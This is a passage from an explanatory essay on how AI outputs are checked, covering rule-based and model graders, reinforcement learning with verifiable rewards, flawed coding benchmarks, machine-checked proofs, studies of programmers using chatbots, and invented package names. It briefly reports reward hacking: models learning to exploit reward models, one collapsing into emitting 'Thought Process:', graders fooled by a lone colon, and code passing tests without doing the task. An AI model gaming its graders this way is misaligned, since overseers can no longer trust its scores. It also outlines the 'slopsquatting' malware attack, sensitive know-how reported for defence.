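The first condition allows many right answers, such as the different correct programs for prime numbers. It fails when an answer suits one person but not another and the question doesn't show which of them is asking. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) proves that no checker with fixed rules can be fully accurate in that case.

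In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), a program took a median of 132 milliseconds to check whether a proposed example refuted a mathematical claim. People who checked claims against Wikipedia paragraphs took more than a thousand times as long.

Persuasive wording is a particular problem when a language model does the grading. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of faulty checkers and the training that relies on them. In one study, language models could be led to approve an answer consisting of a single colon. One of Codex's wrong answers to the prime-number task included comments explaining its method. The comments made the answer look more careful but did not affect its output for the number 1.

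People can agree on a standard and still disagree about whether an answer meets it. Doctors, for example, may agree that the best advice is whatever leaves patients healthiest, but disagree about whether a particular reply would do that.

### When checking is easier than solving

Jason Wei, who also led the work on SimpleQA, points out in a 2025 essay, *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, that some tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku can take a long time to solve, but anyone can quickly check a finished one. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Other tasks are harder to check than to do. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but it would take years to find out whether it is good for people. Fact-checking an essay or a chatbot's long answer can also take longer than writing it.

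Wei points out that preparation can make checking easier. An answer key makes a maths problem trivial to mark, and good tests let people check code without reading through it. SimpleQA's trainers prepared in the same way by researching every answer in advance.

Most people who ask a chatbot for a fact or a program have no answer key or tests. But someone who wants a program can often write a few tests, because they know what it should do in easy cases. A person who couldn't write a function to identify prime numbers may still know that 11 is prime and 4 isn't. Someone who asks where a boxer was born usually doesn't already know the answer.

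Checking a program is easy only for behaviour that someone thinks to test. A layperson can see whether photos load on a website like Instagram, but not whether the site leaks passwords, so Wei goes too far when he writes that any layperson can quickly check whether such a site works properly.

### Five kinds of answer, from easiest to hardest to check

| Kind of answer | Usual check | Main weakness |
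|---|---|---|
| Machine-checked proof | A program checks every step | It may prove a different statement from the one intended |
| Program | A test suite | The tests cover only some inputs |
| Numerical answer | Comparison with a known number | A lucky guess or a faulty method can give the right number |
| Short fact | Comparison with a reference answer | The reference depends on sources that may be wrong or out of date |
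| Long advice | Judgement by experts or a language model | Graders disagree, and omissions are hard to spot |

Proofs give a clearer verdict than tests because a valid proof covers every case, while a program can pass its tests and still be wrong. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) gave HumanEval about 80 times as many tests, and nearly all models' scores fell.

The case for ranking programs above numerical answers is less obvious, because checkers that compare numbers by fixed rules seldom accept a wrong one. According to Gupta and Joshi, at least 99% of the maths answers these checkers accept are right. But on average the checkers also reject 7% to 14% of right answers, often because of notation, such as "0.5" when the reference answer is "1/2". Four set-ups of widely used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same correct but rewritten answers.

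Tests avoid most of this trouble because they check what a program does, regardless of how it is written. The program also has to get several outputs right, which is hard to do by luck. For simple arithmetic, though, an answer key could give a clearer verdict than running a program, if the key is good and the tests are weak.

Short facts rank lower because no calculation can confirm them. Somebody has to look them up, and the sources may conflict. Fixed rules also handle answers in words badly, so testers often use a language model as the grader. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison on maths problems in which a rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of right ones, while a language model accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones. Language models do better with short reference answers, so short facts still rank well above long advice.

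Long advice comes last because it doesn't reliably meet any of the five conditions. Even physicians may disagree about it, and advice can be dangerous even if every claim in it is true.

### Using the check to train the model

A check that scores a model can also be used to train it. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. For language models, the score used to come mostly from a reward model, a second model trained to predict which answers people would prefer. *Tulu 3* (2024) replaced the reward model with a simple check that gave 10 points for a right answer and none for a wrong one, and named this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

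*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a version that compares several attempts at the same task:

advantage = (reward − average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards

Three of Codex's eight answers to the prime-number task passed. If each of those gets a reward of 1 and the others get 0, the average reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.48. The right answers therefore each get an advantage of 1.29, and the wrong ones −0.77. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

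If all eight had passed or all had failed, every reward would equal the average and the model would learn nothing from the task. For an Epoch AI newsletter, Barber and Denain interviewed people who build or use training tasks for AI companies, and several wanted tasks that the model already solves at least 2% to 3% of the time.

DeepSeek built its first model of this kind, R1-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning to a general language model without first training it on worked examples. During training, the model's accuracy on AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

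The method also reinforces any mistakes in the check. Gupta and Joshi describe a model trained on the verdicts of another language model, which tended to approve anything that opened like reasoning. By the end of training, 94% of the trained model's outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:". DeepSeek avoided reward models for maths and code because the model being trained learns to exploit them, but it found no equally dependable check for writing.

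### Has progress been faster where checks exist?

Wei expects AI to improve fastest at tasks that are easy to check, a prediction he calls "verifier's law". He points out that most AI benchmarks have been easy to check and that models have solved them. But he thinks a benchmark that was hard to check would be unlikely to become popular. If so, popular benchmarks are weak evidence of how fast models improve at tasks that are hard to check.

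The same problem affects METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), which compared progress on nine benchmarks. It measured the length of task, in human working time, that a model had a 50% chance of completing. This length doubled every two to six months for software, mathematics and science questions, but about every 20 months for Tesla's self-driving system. That fits Wei's prediction, but driving differs from mathematics in many other ways. METR also warns that benchmark tasks nearly always take little effort to score, which makes them easier to improve on through reinforcement learning.

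Automatic scoring can also exaggerate progress. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that AI agents do substantially worse when graders judge their work as a whole.

Comparing training stages of a single model is more informative because the underlying language model stays the same. DeepSeek published scores before and after two stages of R1's training. In the first stage, it rewarded right answers to reasoning problems. In the second, it continued this and, near the end, also rewarded general helpfulness, as scored by a reward model.

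| Test | How it is scored | Reasoning stage | Final stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | Matching a number | 59.0 → 74.0 | 78.1 → 79.8 |
| Codeforces (programming contests) | Running the program | 1,534 → 1,687 | 1,746 → 2,029 |
| SimpleQA (short facts) | Reference answer | 17.8 → 28.2 | 24.9 → 30.1 |
| ArenaHard (open requests) | Language model as grader | 77.0 → 73.2 | 75.6 → 92.3 |

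(The model had some other training between the two stages.)

The reasoning stage raised scores in mathematics and programming, while the ArenaHard score fell slightly, as Wei would predict. But the SimpleQA score also rose sharply, although the stage wasn't designed to teach obscure facts. In the final stage, the ArenaHard score rose by almost 17 points, so scores can climb quickly without an objective check, at least when a language model does the grading. DeepSeek used the reward model for only the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer use risked teaching the model being trained to exploit it.

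*Tulu 3* found smaller and more selective gains. In its 8-billion-parameter model, training with checks raised the score on GSM8K, a test of school-level maths problems, from 84.3 to 87.6. The average over all tests rose only from 64.4 to 64.8, and scores on three knowledge tests fell slightly.

The check itself matters when its results are used to train a model. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that one Qwen model improved steadily on newly written arithmetic problems only when its rewards were correct. Random rewards made training unstable, and reversed ones made performance collapse. The model's maths score had risen even with random rewards, but the paper attributes this mainly to test questions that had leaked into the training data.

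Researchers also disagree about whether this training teaches models anything new. Suppose a model solves a problem in 3% of its attempts (its pass@1), which gives it a 95% chance of solving the problem at least once in 100 attempts (its pass@100). Training might raise its pass@1 to 60% without enabling it to solve any new problems. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) argues that this is mostly what happens, because the original models already produced the successful reasoning in some of their attempts. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) replies that training can extend what a model can solve if the tasks come in a suitable order. Either way, raising pass@1 from 3% to 60% makes a correct answer much more likely for someone who asks only once.

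Training data is a strong alternative explanation for progress in coding. GPT-3 solved none of HumanEval's tasks, while Codex, a GPT model trained on 159 gigabytes of public code, solved 28.8%. Codex got no rewards for passing tests, so the tests measured this improvement but didn't cause it.

The effect of investment on AI's progress in programming is harder to separate from the effect of easy checking. Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic discussed spending over $1 billion in a year on simulated environments for reinforcement learning. One founder told them that AI companies focus on what is both valuable and quantifiable. Programming is both, so demand may have contributed as much to its progress as tests have. But the tests probably attract some of the money, because a company can see quickly whether its spending has worked.

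Models have also improved at work that is harder to check. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026) used thousands of evaluations by workers and found that models had improved rapidly across a broad range of text-based job tasks, though it covered only tasks where AI could plausibly save time. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports stronger performance in tax, legal reasoning and corporate finance.

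Open-ended research has proved harder. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) found preliminary evidence in two case studies that agents can't yet do it on their own. Such projects have no simple check, but they may also be harder in other ways.

*MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) addresses that difficulty by counting "improvement loops", in which an AI system's results are used to make it better. Across 22 fields, the presence of loops was related to how people can check answers, and had little to do with how capable models already were. The count rose from 22 loops to 55 in August 2026, but the same eight fields still had none. This makes it less likely that those fields lack loops simply because models lack the ability, though developers may also have put less money into them.

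Mathematics is probably the best evidence that checks matter apart from market size, because models improved at it about as fast as they did at programming, which has a much larger market. Mathematics was also among the first subjects developers used for this kind of training, since problems with known answers are easy to produce and need no simulated software.

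## When do tests pass wrong code or reject right code?

A test suite runs a program on a limited set of inputs and compares its outputs with the ones the tester expects. Wrong code passes if nobody tests an input on which it fails, and right code fails if the tester expected a different output.

Suppose an online shop needs a program that checks whether a customer has turned 18. A simple version adds 18 to the year in the customer's date of birth and checks whether the resulting date has arrived. For someone born on 29 February 2008, this gives 29 February 2026, which doesn't exist, so the program crashes.

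That birthday comes once in 1,461 days. If a program fails on a share *p* of inputs, the chance that *n* randomly chosen tests all miss the fault is

(1 − p)ⁿ

With eight tests, about as many as HumanEval has per task, the chance of missing the leap-year fault is 99.5%. With 640 tests it is still 65%. A tester who thinks of leap years needs only one test, so choosing inputs carefully is usually more effective than just adding tests.

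### Knowing the right output

That tester still has to decide what the program should do. Countries' laws differ on whether someone born on 29 February turns 18 on 28 February or 1 March. A test that requires 1 March will reject a program that is right for a country that uses 28 February. It can be hard to know what the correct output is, and software engineers call this the test oracle problem. The oracle is whatever the tester uses to judge what is right, such as a written specification, an older program or a person.

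Sometimes testers have no oracle, meaning no way to know the right output. For example, nobody knows the right output of a program that simulates the airflow over a new wing until someone builds the wing. Testers can still check that a mirror-image wing produces a mirror-image flow, but a program that always reported no airflow would also pass that test.

A crash is easier to judge, because it is nearly always wrong, whatever the program is for. Fuzzing tools therefore feed a program huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and watch for crashes. But a shop's website that accepts a single-use voucher twice doesn't crash. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) calls such faults logic bugs, meaning that the software breaks an unwritten rule about how it should behave. Automated tools rarely detect them. Anthropic tried four ways of finding them with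 language models, and the simplest worked best.

### Adding tests to HumanEval

*Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* addressed the shortage of test inputs with a tool called EvalPlus. A language model suggested inputs for each HumanEval task, and EvalPlus automatically altered them to produce many more. A reference solution supplied the expected outputs. The paper tested 14 models, including GPT-4, according to *Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (2023). Another survey, *Evaluating Large Language Models* (2023), reports that pass@k fell by an average of 13.6% to 15.3% with the added tests.

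Those models are obsolete, but the drop in their scores shows that some of the programs previously counted as correct were wrong. Extra tests can't raise a score, because a program has to pass all of them. They don't help if the reference solution is wrong, because tests generated from it repeat its mistake.

### SWE-bench Verified

Each HumanEval task is to write a single short function. SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether models can repair real software. Its tasks come from 12 open-source projects written in Python. Each task is based on an issue (a user's report of a fault or request for a change) that the project's programmers have already dealt with. The model gets the text of the issue and the code as it was before the repair, and has to change the code to resolve the issue.

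The model's change must pass two sets of tests that the model doesn't see. The first set fails on the old code and passes once a person has fixed the issue. The second passes both before and after that fix, so it catches changes that break something else.

Many of the original tasks were vague or had unfair tests. In 2024, OpenAI tried to solve this by having three software engineers independently review each of 1,699 tasks, and it kept 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, OpenAI, 2026). AI companies then routinely reported scores on it when they released new models. By February 2026 the best score was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier.

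OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were the models' fault. It took 138 tasks that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them:

| Flaw | Share of the 138 tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The tests require one particular implementation | 35.5% | The tests look for a function named `get_annotation`, a name the issue never mentions |
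| The tests check things the issue doesn't ask for | 18.8% | The issue describes one fault, but the tests cover three |
| Other flaws | 5.1% | |

The 59.4% applies only to these 138 difficult tasks, and OpenAI didn't audit the other 362. That makes 82 flawed tasks, or 16% of the full 500. If those 82 were impossible without inside knowledge, a flawless programmer would score about 84%, so the best models were already close to the limit.

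### Contamination

Some models were trained on data that included a benchmark's questions or answers, a problem called contamination. SWE-bench is especially exposed to it because its projects and their fixes are public, and AI companies train their models on public code.

OpenAI noticed the problem when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. One came from Django, a widely used toolkit for building websites. Its tests required an option named `edit_only`, which the issue didn't clearly specify. GPT-5.2's reasoning referred to a later version of Django that had added an option with that name.

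OpenAI then used GPT-5 to prompt a chat version of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce details of some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the description of one task and its fix, including the line numbers. GPT-5 had access to the answers and could have given some away, so OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for hints. OpenAI also found evidence that models did better on tasks they had seen, but it does not estimate how many points this added to their scores.

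Contamination matters more for a coding benchmark than for a test of recall such as SimpleQA, where a model is supposed to have learned the facts in training. A programmer who fixes a bug by remembering someone else's fix hasn't shown that they could fix a new one.

Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed". OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, and contamination seems rarer there. The leading models' score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. But OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdraws the recommendation because about 30% of the tasks are broken.

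That estimate comes from two reviews of 286 tasks that an automatic filter had flagged. In the first, AI agents reviewed the tasks and a researcher made the final decision, which gave a count of 200 broken tasks. In the second, five engineers reviewed each task, and they counted 249. Some tests were again too strict, but others were too weak. For 9.4% of all the tasks, the engineers' most common complaint was that an incomplete repair could pass the tests.

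If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Flawed tests can therefore raise a score as well as lower it. Models also sometimes pass tests without doing the task.

### Would the project accept the change?

The maintainers of an open-source project decide which changes to merge (add to the official code), and they care about more than whether the tests pass. In a study published in March 2026, four maintainers of three SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes, 265 of which had passed the benchmark's tests. They didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change.

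The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written repairs that the projects had accepted years before, and would have merged only 68% of them. The researchers therefore divided each model's merge rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its changes merged would get an adjusted score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have turned down roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. The models' adjusted scores were on average 24 percentage points lower than their test scores.

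Some rejected changes were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Others passed every test but broke code elsewhere or didn't fix the reported fault.

These results are probably too pessimistic for current models. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. Each model got one attempt with no feedback, whereas human contributors usually get comments from a maintainer and try again. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the complaints about style.

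The maintainers found few cases of tests rejecting correct code. They reviewed 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and found a valid change for only one task. This does not necessarily contradict OpenAI's audit, because OpenAI's engineers asked whether the tests could reject a correct solution. The maintainers judged changes that models had written, and such a change can be wrong even when the test that rejected it is unfair.

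### Grading by a maintainer's standards

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, has built a benchmark that tests whether a maintainer would merge a model's change (Lu, Pan and colleagues, *Introducing FrontierCode*, 2026). Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) describes a harder version, released in October. More than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each.

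Every task has a list of criteria. A change that fails any criterion marked "blocking" scores zero, and any other change gets a weighted total. The requests are deliberately incomplete, so the model has to work out the rest from the code. If a request mentions a fault that also exists in a neighbouring part of the program, a thorough change fixes it in both places. The models are also expected to reuse existing code and write tests that would catch real faults.

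This is a reasonable answer to the oracle problem, since the maintainer is the person whose view of the right behaviour counts. Cognition published these scores, among others, in October 2026:

| Model | New version (2.0) | Previous version (1.1) | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
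| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| SWE-2 (Cognition) | 23.9% | 50.0% | 26.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

A change can earn partial credit, so the top score of 45.5% doesn't mean that maintainers would merge 45.5% of that model's changes.

The new version separates the models more clearly, with the gap between the best and worst of the eight that Cognition lists growing from 11 points to 28. Cognition has an interest in the result, but its own model fell from third place to sixth, so the new criteria don't seem to favour it.

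FrontierCode 2.0 also includes security repairs, which ordinary tests check poorly because a test can confirm that one known attack fails, but not that every attack does. Even the repairs that projects accept can be unsafe. While checking the tasks, one of Cognition's AI agents found a security hole in a project's own code, and the company reported it to the maintainers. Cognition's reference solution differs from the project's change in 80% of the tasks.

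Judging quality, security and fit with a project takes expertise, and experts disagree. The maintainers would have merged only 68% of the human-written repairs, even though their own projects had already accepted them. Writing the criteria in advance makes marking more consistent, but a different maintainer might have written different criteria.

### Proving that a program can't fail

A machine-checked proof can cover every input instead of a sample. Someone states precisely what the program must do and writes a proof that it does so, and a checking program confirms each step. This used to take so much work that hardly anyone tried it. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, give the example of seL4, an operating system core proven to do exactly what its specification requires. The proof took experts years, although seL4 is only about 8,700 lines long.

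Language models have greatly reduced the work needed for such proofs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports on work with Theorem, a company that specialises in these methods. Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries (code that other programs use). All were already in OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for fuzzing open-source software.

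A fuzz test feeds generated inputs to a chosen part of a library. Anthropic and Theorem turned these tests into statements about all possible inputs, and Claude proved those statements. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 such tests and inputs of up to 64 MB. For any of these inputs, the program finishes without crashing, misusing memory or failing one of its built-in checks. Testing could not have established this, because the number of possible 64 MB inputs has more than 150 million digits.

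*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that the proofs run to 180 million lines. OpenNET, a Russian technology site, gives more detail in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). A program with 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or 33 lines per instruction. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them. One bug, in the libexpat library, let certain inputs write past the end of the memory set aside for them.

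A proof guarantees only the property it states. A library could be proven never to crash and still turn every photograph upside down. Anthropic and Theorem's proofs also assume a simplified model of Linux and of RISC-V, a type of processor that few home computers use. The proofs don't cover the same library compiled for another processor, because the compiled instructions are different.

OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the Linux version of zlib, which compresses data, follows its published specification. This is a stronger property than never crashing because it covers whether the output is right.

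A program can also fail in code that its proofs don't cover. A program called lean-zip has proofs for its compression and decompression code, but it crashed on a 156-byte file that listed the size of its contents as several exabytes (billions of gigabytes), because it tried to reserve that much memory. Nobody had verified the code that reads the listed size.

The formal statement being proved may also be wrong. Tolmach and Klaus, whose company sells software verification, describe a test in which a model had to translate a deliberately false claim into formal language: if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The right answer is 45, because 3ˣ⁺² is 3ˣ × 9. The model's translation added the condition that *x* is a natural number. No natural number makes 3ˣ equal to 5, so the "if" part can never be true, and in logic an "if … then" statement with an impossible condition counts as true. The checker would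 therefore accept a valid but useless proof of the translated statement.

In another study they cite, an AI agent translated graduate-level mathematics into formal statements. The checker could process 89.5% of them, but only 60.5% meant the same as the original. As proofs become easier to produce, more of the work is deciding what to prove. People still face the test oracle problem, but now they face it when they write the specification instead of the tests.

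### Finding and repairing the errors

Tests can pass wrong code and reject right code, just as graders can make both mistakes with factual answers, but the mistakes tests make are much easier to deal with. Anyone who suspects the age-checking program is faulty can enter 29 February 2008 again and watch it crash. Results sometimes vary with the operating system or Python version, as they did in some of the original SWE-bench tasks, but programmers can usually reproduce a failure by recreating the conditions.

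A failed test also helps locate the fault. When SWE-bench Verified's tests rejected good solutions for lacking a function named `get_annotation`, the error message included that name. An engineer could compare the name with the issue and see that the fault was in the test rather than the program.

Once someone has corrected the program or the test, a computer can run everything again with little effort. EvalPlus could re-mark programs with its longer test suites without anyone reading the code. Programmers also keep the input that exposed a fault as a permanent test, so they notice if the fault returns.

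Correcting a factual grade usually takes new research or another expert. When the four physicians disagreed about GPT-4's answers on gynaecological cancers, nobody could run the answers to find out who was right. Running a working program also can't resolve a disagreement between two maintainers about whether it is clear enough to merge.

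## For programming questions, is a chatbot better than a web search?

Before ChatGPT, programmers with a problem often searched the web and ended up on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions. The first thorough comparison of ChatGPT and Stack Overflow used GPT-3.5, so its error rates are out of date. Its description of the kinds of error is still useful, because many of the errors weren't in the code.

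### ChatGPT and Stack Overflow in 2023

For *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (2023), Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues gave ChatGPT 517 questions from Stack Overflow. They compared its answers, sentence by sentence, with the accepted human answer, official documentation and other web pages. They counted an answer as wrong if it contained even one error. The labelling took about 216 hours, or 25 minutes per answer.

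By this strict standard, 52% of the answers were wrong. Of the wrong answers, 54% misunderstood the question or a concept in it, 36% stated something false, 28% contained faulty code and 12% misused technical terms, with some overlap. Most wrong answers therefore had no faulty code for a reader to catch by running it. ChatGPT got 58% of rarely viewed questions wrong, compared with 45% of popular ones.

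The 52% can't be compared with an error rate for Stack Overflow, because the accepted human answers were part of the standard for judging errors. Forum answers can also be out of date. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study of Obsolete Answers on Stack Overflow*, found that 58.4% of the site's obsolete answers were probably already obsolete when first posted. Users later updated only about a fifth of the obsolete answers.

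Kabir and colleagues also asked 12 programmers to judge pairs of answers, one from ChatGPT and one from a person. The programmers could run the code and read documentation, but couldn't look at Stack Overflow. They rated the human answers 4.41 out of 5 for correctness and ChatGPT's 3.21. But they missed the errors in 39% of ChatGPT's wrong answers, even though all of them had tested code from at least one answer. They each got through about five pairs in 20 minutes, or roughly two minutes per answer, so programmers with a real problem to solve might well catch more.

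### The same tasks with and without AI

Newer experiments give programmers a task, let some use AI and others only the ordinary web, and see whose programs work.

In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, Bergh and Vassar (2026) had 55 computer science students write three short functions in C. One group used ChatGPT and the other used Google without its AI features. Automated tests marked the code.

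Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) recruited 44 professional developers for *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*. Each did two Java tasks, one without AI and one with GitHub Copilot, an AI assistant built into the code editor. The easier task was to set up an encrypted connection to a server. The harder one was to let a program count a user's unread Gmail messages with the user's permission.

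In *ChatGPT* (2026), Anderson, Vaz Pereira and colleagues asked ten advanced students with industry experience to repair the registration feature in an unfamiliar 35,000-line program. Students in *The Effects of GitHub Copilot on Computing Students' Programming Effectiveness* (2025) also changed existing code, with and without Copilot.

| Experiment | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Bergh and Vassar | 89% of test points | 69% of test points |
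| Mousavi and colleagues, easier task | All 22 programs worked, 14 minutes | All 22 programs worked, 26 minutes |
| Mousavi and colleagues, harder task | 20 of 22 programs worked, 23 minutes | 10 of 22 programs worked, 62 minutes |
| Anderson and colleagues | 3 of 5 people finished | 1 of 5 people finished |
| *The Effects of GitHub Copilot*, first task | 14 minutes | 21 minutes |

(Times are averages.)

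AI helped in every row of the table, and most clearly on the harder Java task. The experiment by Anderson and colleagues had only ten participants, too few to prove much. The fastest participant had no AI, and finished in 29 minutes after first tracing how the program worked and making two web searches. One ChatGPT user was stuck for an hour because ChatGPT was wrong about what a piece of code was for.

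AI doesn't always save time. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 developers two tasks with a Python library they had never used, and gave some of them an AI assistant. The control group had documentation and web search, according to The Decoder's *AI coding tools hurt learning unless you ask why, Anthropic study finds*. The assistant could write complete, correct solutions, but its users weren't significantly faster on average, partly because some spent more than 30% of the available time writing questions to it.

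They also learned less, scoring 17% lower on a quiz about the library. Similarly, Bergh and Vassar's ChatGPT group answered 41% of questions about the tasks correctly straight afterwards, compared with 53% for the Google group, and the gap was about the same two days later. In *Web vs. LLMs* (Kumar, Prol and colleagues, 2025), an older experiment with GPT-3.5, 32 students studied two programming concepts. Those who used the web did better on a quiz about the harder concept, but no better at fixing a faulty program. A web search may therefore suit someone who wants to learn a tool, even if a chatbot gets the job done sooner. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, people who asked the assistant for explanations kept more of what they learned than those who only asked for code.

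### Why recent comparisons are few

There are few direct comparisons from 2025 and 2026, and they used old models. Three of the experiments above ran on GPT-4o, from 2024.

One reason is that chatbots and web search have largely merged. A coding agent searches documentation, writes a program, runs it, reads the error message and tries again. Kabir and colleagues describe code from ChatGPT that kept lowering a number until the program divided by zero. An agent that ran this code would hit the error and could fix the code before anyone read the answer. The gap in working code is therefore probably wider now than in the table, though none of these experiments tested such an agent.

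In *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (2026), most users reported that AI assistants had made them more productive and had replaced Stack Overflow and Google searches. This shift makes it harder to find a fair control group. Anderson and colleagues had to forbid Google's AI Overviews, and one participant still opened two by mistake. Mousavi and colleagues excluded five people for breaking the rules, some because they seemed to have used AI when it wasn't allowed.

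### Code that works but isn't secure

All 44 programs for the easier Java task connected to the server, but none was secure. When opening the encrypted connection, no program, whether written with or without Copilot, checked that the server's certificate, a kind of digital identity card, carried the name of the intended server. Without this check, an attacker with a certificate for another website can pose as the server and read the traffic. The programs still ran normally because no attacker was present.

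None of the solutions to the harder task was fully secure either, and using Copilot did not significantly change which mistakes developers made. Few of them noticed their mistakes, and across both tasks they acknowledged only 11 times that their code was insecure, although Mousavi and colleagues had told them that security would count.

Asking for a security review helps, but not reliably. The researchers reopened 38 of the Copilot chats and asked Copilot to improve the code according to security best practices. It corrected 13 of 14 programs that used an outdated encryption standard or didn't specify a safe one, but added the missing name check in only 42% of cases. For the Gmail task, it didn't mention several of the missing protections.

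Mousavi and colleagues summarise earlier experiments with mixed results. In one, 47 people wrote significantly less secure code with an AI assistant. In another, with 25 people, Copilot improved security only on complex problems.

Code copied from a forum is no safer than code from a chatbot. *Just another copy and paste?* (2024) found 248 vulnerabilities in ChatGPT's code and 302 in code from Stack Overflow answers, a difference that could be due to chance. The models have changed since then, and recent comparisons with forum code are scarce.

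### What running the code settles

A programmer can settle some questions by running code, and others only partly or not at all:

| Question | Does running the code settle it? |
|---|---|
| Does this function sort dates correctly? | Yes, for the dates that someone tries |
| Does this change stop the crash? | Yes, if the programmer can make the crash happen again |
| Which of these two libraries is faster? | Yes, for a particular computer and task |
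| Is this login secure? | Only against the attacks that someone tries |
| Which library should we adopt? | Only in part |
| Is this design sound? | Hardly, until people have used and changed the software for some time |

Even in the first row, the result depends on the quality of the tests, and maintainers would have rejected many changes that passed SWE-bench Verified. Tests can also check some aspects of security. All 44 Java programs would have failed a test that connected them to a server with the wrong name on its certificate.

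Running code only partly helps programmers choose a library. Programmers at an online shop can install two payment libraries and measure their speed, but no test shows whether volunteers will still be maintaining either one in three years. A web search can find release dates and users' complaints, and a chatbot with web access can summarise them, but someone still has to decide how much each matters to the shop. The experiments above didn't include such choices, so they give no reason to prefer a chatbot here.

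Such judgements may take up more of a programmer's time as agents write more of the code. In *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, Choudhuri (2026) surveyed 331 developers at Microsoft and argues that AI supplies skill faster than it can reliably judge its own work, leaving developers to supply the missing judgement. The survey relied on developers' descriptions of their own work and did not test anyone's judgement.

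### Packages that don't exist

Code can also contain factual errors. Most programs depend on packages, ready-made software that programmers install by name from a public registry, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. Language models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. *PackMonitor* (2026) treats this as a special case of the made-up facts in ordinary chatbot answers and proposes a way to prevent it.

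If a chatbot makes up a package name that nobody has registered, the installation fails and exposes the mistake at once. But anyone with an email address can upload a package under an unused name. An attacker can ask a model for code many times, collect the names it makes up, and register one of them with malware inside. The next person who follows the model's advice then installs the malware without an error. Security researchers call this attack "slopsquatting".

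Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, asked five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, about 40,000 programming questions each. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the package names each model mentioned didn't exist. All five models made up 104 of the same names, so a malicious package published under one of those names could reach users of several companies' models.

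Attackers don't seem to exploit this often yet. Of 2,282 made-up names, people registered 25 within about six months, and only one of those is known to have carried malware. Some of the others may belong to researchers who wanted to keep attackers out. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

Even a simple check of whether a package exists can go wrong. Churilov's earlier figures for made-up packages were too high because the check used an old list and counted some newer packages as made up. It also counted correct code as wrong when a package had one name for installation and another inside a program. After Churilov checked the live registries and allowed for such names, every model's rate fell by about a fifth.

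A wrong name can also belong to a real package. Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, built a detector for bad package names and tested it on models that run on a user's own computer. Half of the names it flagged were on PyPI, as poor-quality lookalikes of well-known projects. One was `pil`. Programs load a popular image library under the name PIL, but programmers have to install it as `pillow`. Churilov's rates leave out mistakes like this because the package exists.

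A harmless lookalike will probably cause an error as soon as the program calls a function the package doesn't have. A malicious one may already have run harmful code by then. An agent that looks up each name in the registry could avoid packages that don't exist, but Churilov didn't test agents, and the lookup wouldn't show whether a package is the intended one. Copying the name from the project's official website is safer.

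### Is the comparison cleaner than for health or news?

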